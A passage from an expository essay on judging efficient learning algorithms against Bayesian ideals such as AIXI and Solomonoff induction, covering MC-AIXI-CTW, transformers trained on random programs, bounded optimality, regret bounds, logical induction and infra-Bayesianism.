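The learning component of MC-AIXI-CTW is an exact Bayesian mixture, so it has the guarantees that hold when the mixture includes the model generating the data (realizability). Suppose a tree with eight end nodes generates the data. Over 100,000 bits, the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the tree and its probabilities by at most about 77 bits. About 15 of these bits come from not knowing the tree's shape in advance, and the other 62 come from having to learn its eight probabilities.

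The class is very small compared with AIXI's. For example, a short program can generate data in which each bit repeats the bit from 30 positions earlier with probability 0.9. A suffix tree can reach that earlier bit only by also branching on the 29 bits in between, so it needs about a billion end nodes. The guarantee then gives no useful bound until the agent has seen more than a billion bits. In Pac-Man, each cycle takes up 26 bits and the trees looked back about 96 bits, so the agent remembered fewer than four cycles. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

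"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" proves that, in environments with a short memory and fixed rules, its agent's estimates of a policy's value converge to the true values. The paper also argues that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. It acknowledges that this argument is not completely rigorous, because the theorem behind it covers countable classes of environments, while context tree weighting averages over a continuum of probabilities.

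The results therefore show exact agreement with a mixture over a small class and good scores on small problems. They do not measure how close the agent is to AIXI, even though its design copies AIXI's formula term by term.

### Later agents

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared a Bayesian agent with alternatives such as Thompson sampling and BayesExp in small gridworlds, using AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser. In one set of experiments, the agent's only uncertainty was which square contained a reward dispenser. It needed only one hypothesis per square, so exact Bayesian updating took little computation and the prior always included the true hypothesis.

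The Bayesian agent found the dispenser more efficiently than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling picks one square, goes there and waits for a whole planning period before it picks another, while the Bayesian agent can check several squares on the way. These experiments illustrate how the agents differ when the true environment is in a tiny model class, but do not test whether any of them would work with a rich one.

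Other researchers have enlarged the class. Veness and colleagues had suggested replacing the most recent bits with arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history, which leaves the CTW recursion intact. A single branch can then depend on something far in the past, such as whether the bit 30 positions ago was a 1. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng (2022) developed this idea in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Their agent selects useful questions from a large set written in formal logic. They tested it on controlling simulated epidemics in contact networks. But the guarantee now depends on whether the agent selects the right questions.

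In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2024), a human operator can add new candidate models while the agent is running. The agent adjusts its prior to make room for them and still computes an exact mixture over the enlarged set. This addresses the case where all the original models are wrong, which more data cannot fix. However, the operator must think of a better model, much as hypotheses are supplied from outside in Putnam's account of science.

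### Why log loss leads to a mixture

Designers of neural networks do not have to choose a class that is easy to compute with, but they have no guarantee that the network computes the mixture correctly.

The method trains the network for low log loss on sequences from randomly drawn sources. The Bayesian mixture has the lowest expected loss on such data, and the earlier example with three hypotheses shows why. Suppose that of 3,200 training sequences, 1,600 are all ones, 800 alternate and 800 are coin flips. All the alternating sequences and about 100 of the coin-flip sequences begin with 1, 0, 1. The next symbol is 0 in all 800 alternating sequences and in about 50 of those coin-flip sequences, so it is 0 in about 850 of 900 cases.

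If an event has frequency q, a predictor that gives it probability p has an average loss of

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p = q. After 1, 0, 1, the best prediction for a 0 is therefore 850/900 = 17/18. This is exactly what Bayes' rule gave, although the network does not know which source produced which sequence and nobody has calculated a posterior. The same holds for every other history, so the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the Bayesian mixture, with prior weights equal to the frequencies of the sources in training.

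Training can reach this optimum only if the network can represent the mixture and the training algorithm finds the right weights. The example also assumes that each history appears many times in training, but in practice almost none of the longer histories appear twice. The network's predictions after a new history therefore depend on how it generalizes, which the argument about frequencies does not establish.

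The method works well in simple cases. In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small prediction and slot-machine problems for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal behavior. The networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, and their internal states carried much of the same information. This is evidence that trained networks can closely approximate a Bayesian mixture in both predictions and actions, but only for sources with a few unknown parameters.

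### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied the method to a universal machine. If the training sequences are the outputs of random programs, the optimal predictor is Solomonoff induction. These programs may be too long or run forever, so the researchers limited their length, running time and output. They proved that the distribution of the samples approaches Solomonoff's as these limits grow.

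A network trained on the outputs of random programs run under a time limit would learn to approximate time-limited Solomonoff induction if it could represent the distribution of those outputs and training succeeded. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. For large time limits, secure cryptography is also an obstacle to efficient prediction, because conditioning on a history is hard even though drawing samples is easy.

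The machine runs BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions for moving along a memory tape, changing numbers on it, looping and printing. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most outputs were simple repetitions, and only about one program in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern.

Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also studied drawing programs from a different distribution. They prove that the resulting prior is still universal if the distribution is computable and gives every finite beginning of a program a positive probability but every individual infinite program a probability of zero. Choosing such a distribution amounts to choosing another universal machine. A distribution they fitted to interesting programs raised the share of interesting outputs from 0.02 to 2.5 percent, but they had not yet retrained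 their networks on it when they reported their results.

The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes. The most important were transformers and LSTMs. Transformers, the design behind current language models, process all earlier symbols at once. LSTMs process one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size memory. The researchers trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols, from one of three kinds of data.

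#### Suffix trees

The first kind of data came from random suffix trees with a depth of up to 24. CTW computes the exact Bayesian mixture for this data, so the networks' predictions can be compared with it. The largest transformer matched CTW's total loss on 6,000 test sequences, and the largest LSTM came very close. In the example that Grau-Moya and colleagues show, the transformer's step-by-step predictions are almost indistinguishable from CTW's.

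This is the best evidence that a trained network can approximate a Bayesian mixture over a large class. But half the trees in this distribution have depth 0, which makes them coins of unknown bias, and about 70 percent have a depth of at most 2. A network can therefore perform well on average without predicting deep trees well. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that performance was similar across tree depths, although the networks had more trouble with contexts of medium length. The researchers had too little data on contexts of 11 bits or more for reliable figures. Li and Teng's results show that a predictor can perform well on average and still make very large errors in rare environments.

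#### Algorithmic tasks

The second kind of data mixed 15 tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not compare the networks with an exact mixture over these tasks, so the results are evidence only of good scores.

#### Random programs

For the outputs of random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues had to compare the networks' loss with an upper limit on the ideal's loss. If a 50-instruction program prints a sequence, the ideal's loss is at most 50 × log₂ 7, or about 140 bits, because the program contributes at least 7^−50 to the sequence's probability. Before calculating this limit, they removed instructions that had no effect on the output, which often shortened the programs by a third.

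All the networks did better than this limit, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones. This is not trivial, because the limit is calculated from the program that generated each sequence, which the networks did not see. But the limit ignores every other program that prints the same sequence, and these may be numerous or much shorter. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe it as quite loose. The scores are therefore good, but we can't tell from them how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction. For example, if the limit were 140 bits and Solomonoff induction had a loss of 30 bits, a network with a loss of 100 bits would beat the limit and still be far from the ideal.

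#### Transfer

A universal predictor should also do well on data unlike its training data. The networks trained on random programs did better than uniform guessing on the suffix trees and the algorithmic tasks, although the transformers' accuracy on the algorithmic tasks rose only a little. Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, because any predictor that detects repeated symbols will usually beat it. The result resembles universal prediction, but a few simple heuristics could also produce it.

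### Longer sequences

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. All the networks got worse after symbol 256, where the training sequences ended. The transformers deteriorated very quickly, often to losses ten times as large as those of the other networks, while the LSTMs performed best.

By contrast, an exact Bayesian mixture predicts better with more data if the true source is in its class. Each time the sequence doubles in length, the upper bound on CTW's total extra loss rises by only about half a bit per leaf of the true tree. The transformers therefore match CTW only within the length they trained on. They were trained on log loss over the first 256 symbols, which does not constrain their predictions for later symbols. They also received each symbol's position as an input and had never seen the inputs for later positions.

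This failure shows that a network can match a mixture's predictions without learning a general procedure for computing them. CTW can keep computing its mixture for millions of symbols because it applies the same update at every step. Training the network on longer sequences would move the point where it fails, but would not guarantee correct predictions beyond that point.

### From small networks to language models

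Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to generalize from their prompts may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in a review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that training a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across many tasks implicitly teaches it to infer the task from its context, as a Bayesian would. On this view, most of the computation for Bayesian inference happens during training, and the finished model needs little computation for each prediction.

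Li and Teng note that the review leaves open how much of this account holds when the network cannot represent the truth and training is imperfect. Both conditions apply to every real language model.

Even a language model trained perfectly on text would also differ from the universal prior. It would reproduce the distribution of its training text, which is a mixture over whatever produces such text and need not give reasonable weight to an arbitrary short program. Grau-Moya and colleagues regard training on text as an advantage over random programs, because text written by people fits the tasks people care about.

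Companies train their models further with human feedback and reinforcement learning. This stage does not minimize log loss on text, so the argument applies at most to the model as it was before this stage. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI showed that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test much better before this further training than after it.

#### Compression

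Low log loss and good compression are the same thing, because a predictor that gives a file probability p can encode it in about −log p bits. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large models are strong compressors only if one ignores the size of the models. A model with 70 billion two-byte parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. If it shrinks a one-gigabyte file to 0.1 gigabytes, the model and the compressed file together are still far larger than the original.

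Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for smaller transformers that could compete with standard compression programs even when the parameters count towards the compressed size. They trained models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. Small models could compress several types of data well, but they generally did poorly on types they had not seen in training. This suggests that they learned regularities of particular kinds of data, whereas a universal predictor would have adapted to the new kind after a limited loss.

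#### Tests on prompts

A language model with fixed weights can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. They can test whether this learning is Bayesian, without knowing the model's prior, by using prompts whose examples carry no information in their order, such as lists of coin tosses. A Bayesian predictor that treats such data as exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, must meet two conditions.

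The first is that shuffling the examples must not change the prediction. The second, the martingale property, is the one that Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) take up in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* It requires that the predictor not expect its own forecast to drift. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by their probabilities, these average

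$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac57+\tfrac13\times\tfrac47=\tfrac23$$

so the forecast stays the same on average. A predictor that would move to 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail has an average of 0.7. It expects its forecast to rise before it has seen any new data, which no Bayesian would do with exchangeable tosses.

Language models have failed the first condition badly. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Yao Lu and colleagues (2022) gave models such as GPT-3 the same few examples in different orders. Depending on the order, accuracy ranged from near chance to near the best known at the time. Those models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may be very different today.

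Such a failure rules out a Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable. It doesn't rule out every Bayesian predictor, because the order of sentences in ordinary text carries information, and a mixture over sources of text may reasonably use it. Any predictor with consistent probabilities is a Bayesian mixture over a class that contains only itself, so asking whether a predictor is Bayesian is meaningful only once the class is specified.

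Passing the tests would not establish much either. A model that passed would resemble a Bayesian predictor in two respects, but its prior could still exclude almost every hypothesis. Laplace's rule, for example, meets both conditions perfectly but can't learn that a sequence alternates.

### Measuring networks by description length

Some researchers have tried to connect neural networks to Solomonoff's theory by proof instead of experiment. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* gives an error bound for a bounded form of induction. To apply it to a trained network, one would have to show that training does at least as well as that form of induction.

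Changing what training minimizes can bring it closer to the theory. Ordinary training counts only the bits needed to encode the data with the network's predictions. A description-length objective adds the bits needed to describe the network, so it favors a more complicated network only if the better predictions save more bits than the longer description adds. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) develops objectives of this kind for transformers, with guarantees that hold in the limit. It also constructs a version that changes smoothly with the network's weights, so standard training methods can work with it.

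On an algorithmic task, their objective favored a simple solution that generalized well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find it. A proof about the network that minimizes the objective therefore did not apply to the network that training produced.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* applies a similar quantity to search. If a model gives a successful chain of steps h a probability of 2^−ℓ, and carrying out those steps takes time T, a universal search guided by the model finds the solution in a time of about

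$$2^{\ell}\,T$$

Levin search has the same form, with the length of a program in place of ℓ. Learning from past solutions can shorten the code for the next one. If ℓ falls from 100 to 30, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 10^9. Training could therefore make a universal search practical for familiar kinds of problems, but we can't use the formula to predict how much a given network will shorten the code. For a problem unlike any in its training, ℓ may not fall at all.

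## Should efficient algorithms be judged by closeness to a Bayesian agent?

Closeness to a Bayesian agent measures how far an efficient algorithm falls short, but not how much of the loss a better efficient algorithm could avoid. In the 128-bit key example, an exact Bayesian predictor loses at most 128 bits, while every efficient predictor loses about a million bits. A program that always answers 1/2 is therefore far from the Bayesian ideal, even though it is about as good as an efficient program can be. Researchers disagree about whether the Bayesian agent is still the right standard in such cases, and several have proposed alternatives.

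### Reasons to keep the ideal

Comparing a program with an exact Bayesian agent helps to separate two causes of bad predictions. If an exact Bayesian with the same prior would predict the sequence no better, the program needs more data or a different prior. If the Bayesian would predict it well, the data contain the answer, but the program lacks the computation to extract it.

An unreachable ideal can also guide research. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mainly as a foil, but they also call it an inspiration, because they want to understand agents inside the world as clearly as they understand AIXI. The draft of *The Trouble with Bayes* argues for a more practical benefit, that someone with a universal prior would draw consistent conclusions across related problems instead of treating each dataset in isolation.

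The best-known mathematical argument comes from Abraham Wald's complete class theorems of the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if it is Pareto optimal across possible worlds. Wald proved, under conditions that hold in simple finite problems, that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. He also proved that for every inadmissible rule, some admissible rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.

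For example, coin A lands heads 80 percent of the time and coin B 40 percent. Someone tosses one of them once, and you have to guess which coin it was.

| Rule | Errors if it was A | Errors if it was B | Prior probability of A for which the rule is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 0% | 100% | 3/4 or more |
| Guess A after heads, B after tails | 20% | 40% | 1/3 to 3/4 |
| Always guess B | 100% | 0% | 1/3 or less |
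| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | None |

Guessing at random is not optimal for any prior, and the second rule beats it with either coin. But "always guess A" is admissible even though it ignores the toss. Jacob Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* compares Bayesian rules to local optima, because you can know that the best rule is one of them without knowing which one to use. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, so admissibility excludes none of them.

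The theorem also compares rules only by their errors, so the Bayesian rule that beats an efficient rule may take exponential time to run. In *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, Steinhardt concludes that the best efficient procedure "could easily be non-Bayesian".

Dutch book arguments have a similar weakness. They show that someone whose betting odds violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) points out that the standard argument concerns odds at a single moment, so it does not establish that anyone should update by Bayes' rule. Avoiding every such loss can also be infeasible, because a coherent bettor has to give probability 1 to every logical formula that is true under all assignments, and no known efficient algorithm recognizes all of these. Steinhardt also doubts that the effort would be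 worthwhile. He argues that a trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars should not slow it down to check that no subset of its trades loses money.

### Does approximation solve the problem?

Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian often answer the hardness results by saying that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij reject this answer in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). They cite proofs that approximating the computations in such models is also intractable. They argue that calling an algorithm approximate does not show that it is fast, without denying that brains might use the proposed algorithms.

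A defender can reply that these proofs concern the worst case, while brains and programs face easier problems. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that some restricted problems are tractable, and recommend identifying the restrictions that make them so. For example, standard exact inference in a Bayesian network of 100 yes-or-no variables takes roughly 100 × 2^(w+1) steps, where w is the treewidth, a measure of how far the network is from a tree. That is about 400 steps for a tree, where w is 1, and about 2 × 10^20 when w is 60. Low treewidth makes inference fast regardless of whether the method is described as an approximation.

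Steinhardt goes further and objects to designing algorithms as approximations to Bayesian ones at all. He complains that people speak of "computable approximations to AIXI" as if that were meaningful. His counterexample is sparse recovery, which means finding a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from some weighted sums of them. With a million numbers of which 100 are not zero, there are about 10^442 possible sets of positions, so a Bayesian cannot consider them one by one. But a standard algorithm looks for the list that matches the sums and has the smallest total absolute value. If the weights are random, a few thousand sums are usually enough to find the correct list this way in polynomial time.

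Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Bayesianism is a background theory that should explain why an algorithm works, not a set of algorithms. He said he would try much the same algorithm himself. In this example, an exact Bayesian who knew that the list was sparse would also find the correct list, so the efficient algorithm gives the Bayesian's answer without calculating a posterior. This is a good argument against requiring algorithms to imitate Bayesian calculations, but not against comparing their answers with a Bayesian's.

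An untrusted prior is a more serious problem, because a program can be close to the wrong ideal. Steinhardt prefers methods that guarantee a result for every sequence of data. One commenter on *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* objected that in the worst world everyone dies whatever anyone does, so planning for it gives no reason to choose one action over another. This is a good objection to maximizing the worst-case reward over all worlds. Minimizing worst-case regret avoids it, because every action has zero regret in a world where no action makes a difference.

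### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) to judge a program only against other programs that the same machine can run. For a machine M and a class of environments E, a bounded-optimal program is

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,L_M}V(p,M,E)$$

where $L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on M, and V is the expected performance of p when it runs on M, including the effects of any delay.

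"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses automated mail sorting as an example. Suppose one letter arrives every second. A program that reads the whole address takes 2 seconds per letter and is right 99 percent of the time, but it misses every other letter, so it sorts 49.5 of every 100 letters correctly. A program that reads only the postcode takes 0.8 seconds and is right 90 percent of the time, so it sorts 90 correctly. The second program does better even though it ignores the rest of the address, which an agent with unlimited speed would use.

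When V is the expected reward under AIXI's mixture, bounded optimality ranks programs in the same order as ε-optimality, the Bayesian standard. AIXI has the highest possible V, so the higher a program's V, the closer it is to AIXI's.

Ranking programs by how close they come to AIXI's value can give a different order from ranking them by how often they choose AIXI's actions. One program might choose AIXI's action 99 percent of the time but lose 100 points whenever it differs, for an average loss of 1 point. Another might match AIXI only half the time but lose 0.1 points whenever it differs, for an average loss of 0.05 points. The second program is 20 times closer to AIXI in value, even though it chooses the same action much less often.

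Bounded optimality depends on the chosen distribution over environments, so a dogmatic prior would undermine it too. It also provides no general way to find the best program, and there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker, asymptotic version, which requires a program running on a machine faster by some constant factor to do at least as well as every other program on sufficiently complex problems.

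### Regret against other predictors

Prediction with expert advice compares a learner with a list of predictors instead of an ideal. Steinhardt's example is a bettor who sees the advice of a billion other people before each horse race. If each race costs between 0 and 1, a standard method for weighting advisers loses at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}$$

more in expectation than the best of N advisers over T races. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, this is about 322, or 0.03 per race. Nobody has to assume that an adviser knows the truth.

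However, the method has to update a billion weights after every race, or about 10^30 if the advisers are all programs of up to 100 bits. No shortcut can work for every list. A list with one predictor for each 128-bit key would give a bound of about 6,700 wrong guesses in a million bits, but an efficient predictor makes about 500,000. The hardness results therefore limit this standard too. It can be met efficiently only for a short list, or one with a structure that an algorithm can exploit.

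Regret bounds also guarantee less for actions. The bettor sees how every adviser would have done, but an agent usually sees only the result of the action it took. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note that regret then grows with the square root of the number of policies, instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. With a billion unrelated policies, the standard bound guarantees nothing for about the first 20 billion rounds. In reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting effects, they say such guarantees are usually unattainable even with unlimited computation.

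### Logical induction

A reasoner with limited time can be uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about provable statements, because it gives them all probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposed a market-based standard for such a reasoner.

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every logical sentence. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell shares using strategies that a program can compute in time polynomial in the day number. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader exploits the market if, judged by what the theorems proved so far allow, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no trader can exploit it.

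Suppose a short, fast program lists provable sentences whose proofs are very long. If the prices of these sentences kept falling below 0.90, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect 1 and repeat. It would never risk more than 0.90 at once, and it would gain at least 100 after 1,000 purchases. To prevent this, the reasoner has to learn to give the listed sentences high prices before they are proved. Similarly, if no efficient trader can find a pattern in certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" has to approach 0.1.

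Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable algorithm that meets the criterion. It takes much longer to run than the traders do, so Putnam's argument does not rule it out. They also proved that the limits of its prices dominate the universal prior. At any finite time, however, the prices may be far from these limits.

The algorithm searches for prices at which a growing collection of traders cannot profit, and this search takes an impractical amount of computation. The criterion also gives no useful bound on how long the reasoner takes to learn anything. Kosoy and Pathak explain that efficiency means little without such a bound, because a slow learner can meet a purely asymptotic standard in polynomial time by postponing its calculations until enough rounds have passed. If a calculation takes 2^100 steps, the learner can act arbitrarily for about 2^100 rounds and still succeed in the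 limit.

The criterion also does not ensure good actions. If an agent uses the market to estimate the result of an action it never takes, no trader profits by correcting the estimate.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) builds efficiency into the definition of a good answer. Suppose questions x come from a known distribution, and f(x) is the correct answer, a number. A polynomial-time program P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

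$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]+\varepsilon$$

where ε goes to zero as the questions get longer.

For example, suppose a program must predict the next bit after seeing the first 1,000 bits of a secure pseudorandom generator's output. An exact Bayesian is almost always right, so its average squared error is close to 0. Assigning probability 1/2 to each bit gives an error of 1/4, but no efficient program does noticeably better, so 1/2 is the right answer when the comparison is with other efficient programs.

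Two optimal programs, P and Q, must also nearly agree. Their average, (P + Q)/2, is efficient too, and its squared error is the average of theirs minus a quarter of the expected squared difference between them. If P and Q disagreed substantially, their average would have a substantially lower error than at least one of them, which contradicts their optimality. The expected squared difference is therefore at most 4ε, so with ε = 0.0001, the answers typically differ by no more than 0.02. Kosoy and Appel show that such estimates also obey approximate versions of many laws of probability.

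Kosoy and Appel's guarantee is an average over questions, so errors on rare questions have little effect on it. An optimal program may also be hard to find. In some of their existence results, the program receives extra information that depends on the length of the question, and there may be no algorithm that can compute this information. Their standard applies to answers to separate questions, not to actions with lasting effects.

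### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presented Kosoy and Appel's later theory, infra-Bayesianism, which allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. The theory is a response to a problem with any practical Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses must all be feasible to compute. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes Kosoy's remark that such agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

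In place of a single probability distribution, each hypothesis h is a credal set: a closed, convex set of distributions. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set, so the best reward it can guarantee under h is

$$V_h=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in h}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}^{\pi}[\text{reward}]$$

The agent usually considers several hypotheses and has to learn which are true. A hypothesis is true if the real environment is one of those it allows, so the agent does not need a complete model. The agent's regret is the difference between $V_h$ for a true hypothesis $h$ and the reward the agent gets.

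#### An example with half the bits unknown

Suppose an agent can bet before each of 1,000 bits that the bit will be 1. It gains 1 if right, loses 1 if wrong, and gets 0 if it does not bet. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 1, with no restriction on the odd ones. Under this hypothesis, the best total the agent can guarantee is 500, by betting only on the even bits. A second hypothesis is that all the bits are 1, in which case betting on every bit guarantees 1,000.

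The agent can bet on every bit until an odd-numbered bit is 0, and then only on even-numbered bits. If all the bits are 1, it gets 1,000. If only the first hypothesis is true, it gets at least 499, because it loses at most one bet. This guarantee would hold even if the odd-numbered bits came from a secure generator or a more powerful agent.

Solomonoff induction can also learn some partial patterns. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that a normalized version of it learns to predict the even bits here, even if no program can compute the odd ones. But this predictor is uncomputable, and a Bayesian with a small class of hypotheses has no such general guarantee.

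*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* connects the two theories in another way, by showing that AIXI's usual value function equals a kind of expected value from the theory of imprecise probability when the mixture's missing probability is treated as total ignorance. It also shows that this interpretation can make the value somewhat easier to compute.

#### Bets against a predictor

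*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which a Bayesian loses money. A predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and asks the player one of them. The player can decline to answer. A player who answers wins 1.10 if right and loses 1 if wrong.

Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer does not influence the truth or Omega's choice. Whichever question Omega asks, at least one answer then has a probability of 1/2 or more, so betting seems to be worth at least 0.05. But Omega knows the true answers and can predict Bob's. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so his expected result is

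$$0.25\times1.10-0.75\times1=-0.475$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose its question. Her worst-case payoff is negative for any fixed pair of answers, so she declines and gets 0.

The example is less decisive than it looks. A player who could flip a coin that Omega can't predict would be right half the time and gain 0.05 per round on average. In repeated play, a Bayesian whose prior included the hypothesis that its bets lose three times out of four would also learn to decline. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* anticipates this reply and objects that the Bayesian would have to accept an odd causal structure in which its bet influences the answer.

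#### What infra-Bayesian learners can compute

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved regret bounds for repeated choices without lasting effects, but left open when an efficient algorithm can achieve them. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the bounds to a wider class of problems that includes some reinforcement learning, but also did not address efficiency.

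In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time result for a special case. In each round, the learner picks a point x in a ball and observes an outcome y in another ball. The reward is a known linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that x and the average outcome must satisfy. For example, a hypothesis might fix the total sales of two shops for each advertising budget but not how the sales divide between them. An adversary can choose anything the equations allow.

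The learner represents what it has seen by an ellipsoid, which determines the average outcomes it considers possible for each choice. It repeats the choice with the best worst-case reward, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the observed average is too far from those it considered possible. It can do this only about log T times in T rounds. Repeating each choice for a fixed number of rounds gives a regret of about T^(2/3). If the learner instead stops repeating a choice as soon as the data are surprising enough, the regret falls to about √T. Over a million rounds, that reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, if we ignore constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak say that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement while working from their notes.

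The problem becomes NP-hard under small changes, for example if the outcomes come from a simplex (the generalization of a triangle) instead of a ball. Finding the best choice is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where planning is easy but learning is hard. Partial hypotheses therefore remove the need for a complete model, but the problem can still be computationally hard.

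#### Criticism

Critics object that infra-Bayesian guarantees are weak when conditions are better than the worst case. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 2 on days with good weather and 0 on days with bad weather. After seeing the weather each day, it can touch a hot stove, which lowers its reward by 1. Its only hypothesis is that the stove always burns and the weather can be anything, so the best reward it can guarantee is 0 per day. An agent that touches the stove only on good days gets 1 on those days and 0 on bad ones, so it never has positive regret, even though touching the stove is always a mistake.

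If the weather were always good, adding that hypothesis would rule out this behavior, because the guaranteed reward would rise to 2. But the agent then needs hypotheses that account for most of its good luck, and nobody has shown how rich a class this requires. The regret bound alone does not ensure that an algorithm touches the stove only when some plausible hypothesis recommends it. Defenders reply that a sensible algorithm would behave this way anyway, and they may be right.

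Another dispute is whether partial hypotheses are necessary. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* pointed out that a learner does not always need to be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function returns the size of either the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the largest group with no connections. Both are NP-hard to compute, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a network of 100 points that are all connected to each other, for which the answer is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. A respondent agreed but called such cases contrived, and argued that no class of hypotheses that is feasible to specify and learn would contain an exact description of the universe.

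Infra-Bayesianism also does not solve the problem of traps, because regret still counts a permanent loss that the agent had no way to foresee.

### What each standard guarantees

| Standard | Must the truth be in the class? | Does the guarantee cover action? | Is it computable? | Is it efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a Bayesian mixture | For convergence to the truth, yes; for bounded regret in log loss, no | Only on average over the prior, if the values are close | Not for the universal prior | For narrow classes |
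| Bounded optimality | No, but someone has to choose a distribution over environments | Yes, on average over that distribution | The program is, but finding it may not be | The program is as efficient as the machine requires |
| Regret against listed predictors | No | Weakly, and only for short lists of policies | Yes, for computable predictors | For short or well-structured lists |
| Logical induction | No | No | Yes | No, and it has no useful rates |
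| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | No, but the distribution of questions has to be known | No | The estimator is, but finding it may not be | Yes, by definition |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Some hypothesis has to be true, but it can be partial | Yes, up to the reward the hypothesis guarantees, if there are no traps | For some classes | For one linear class so far |

When researchers can compute the exact Bayesian mixture, as with context tree weighting, they should measure an algorithm's closeness to it directly. Otherwise, it is fairer to compare the algorithm with the best efficient one, because this doesn't penalize it for failing to break a cipher. But the best efficient algorithm is often unknown too, because proving that no efficient algorithm does better usually requires an unproved assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions. In practice, researchers can therefore compare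 an algorithm only with the best alternatives they have found.
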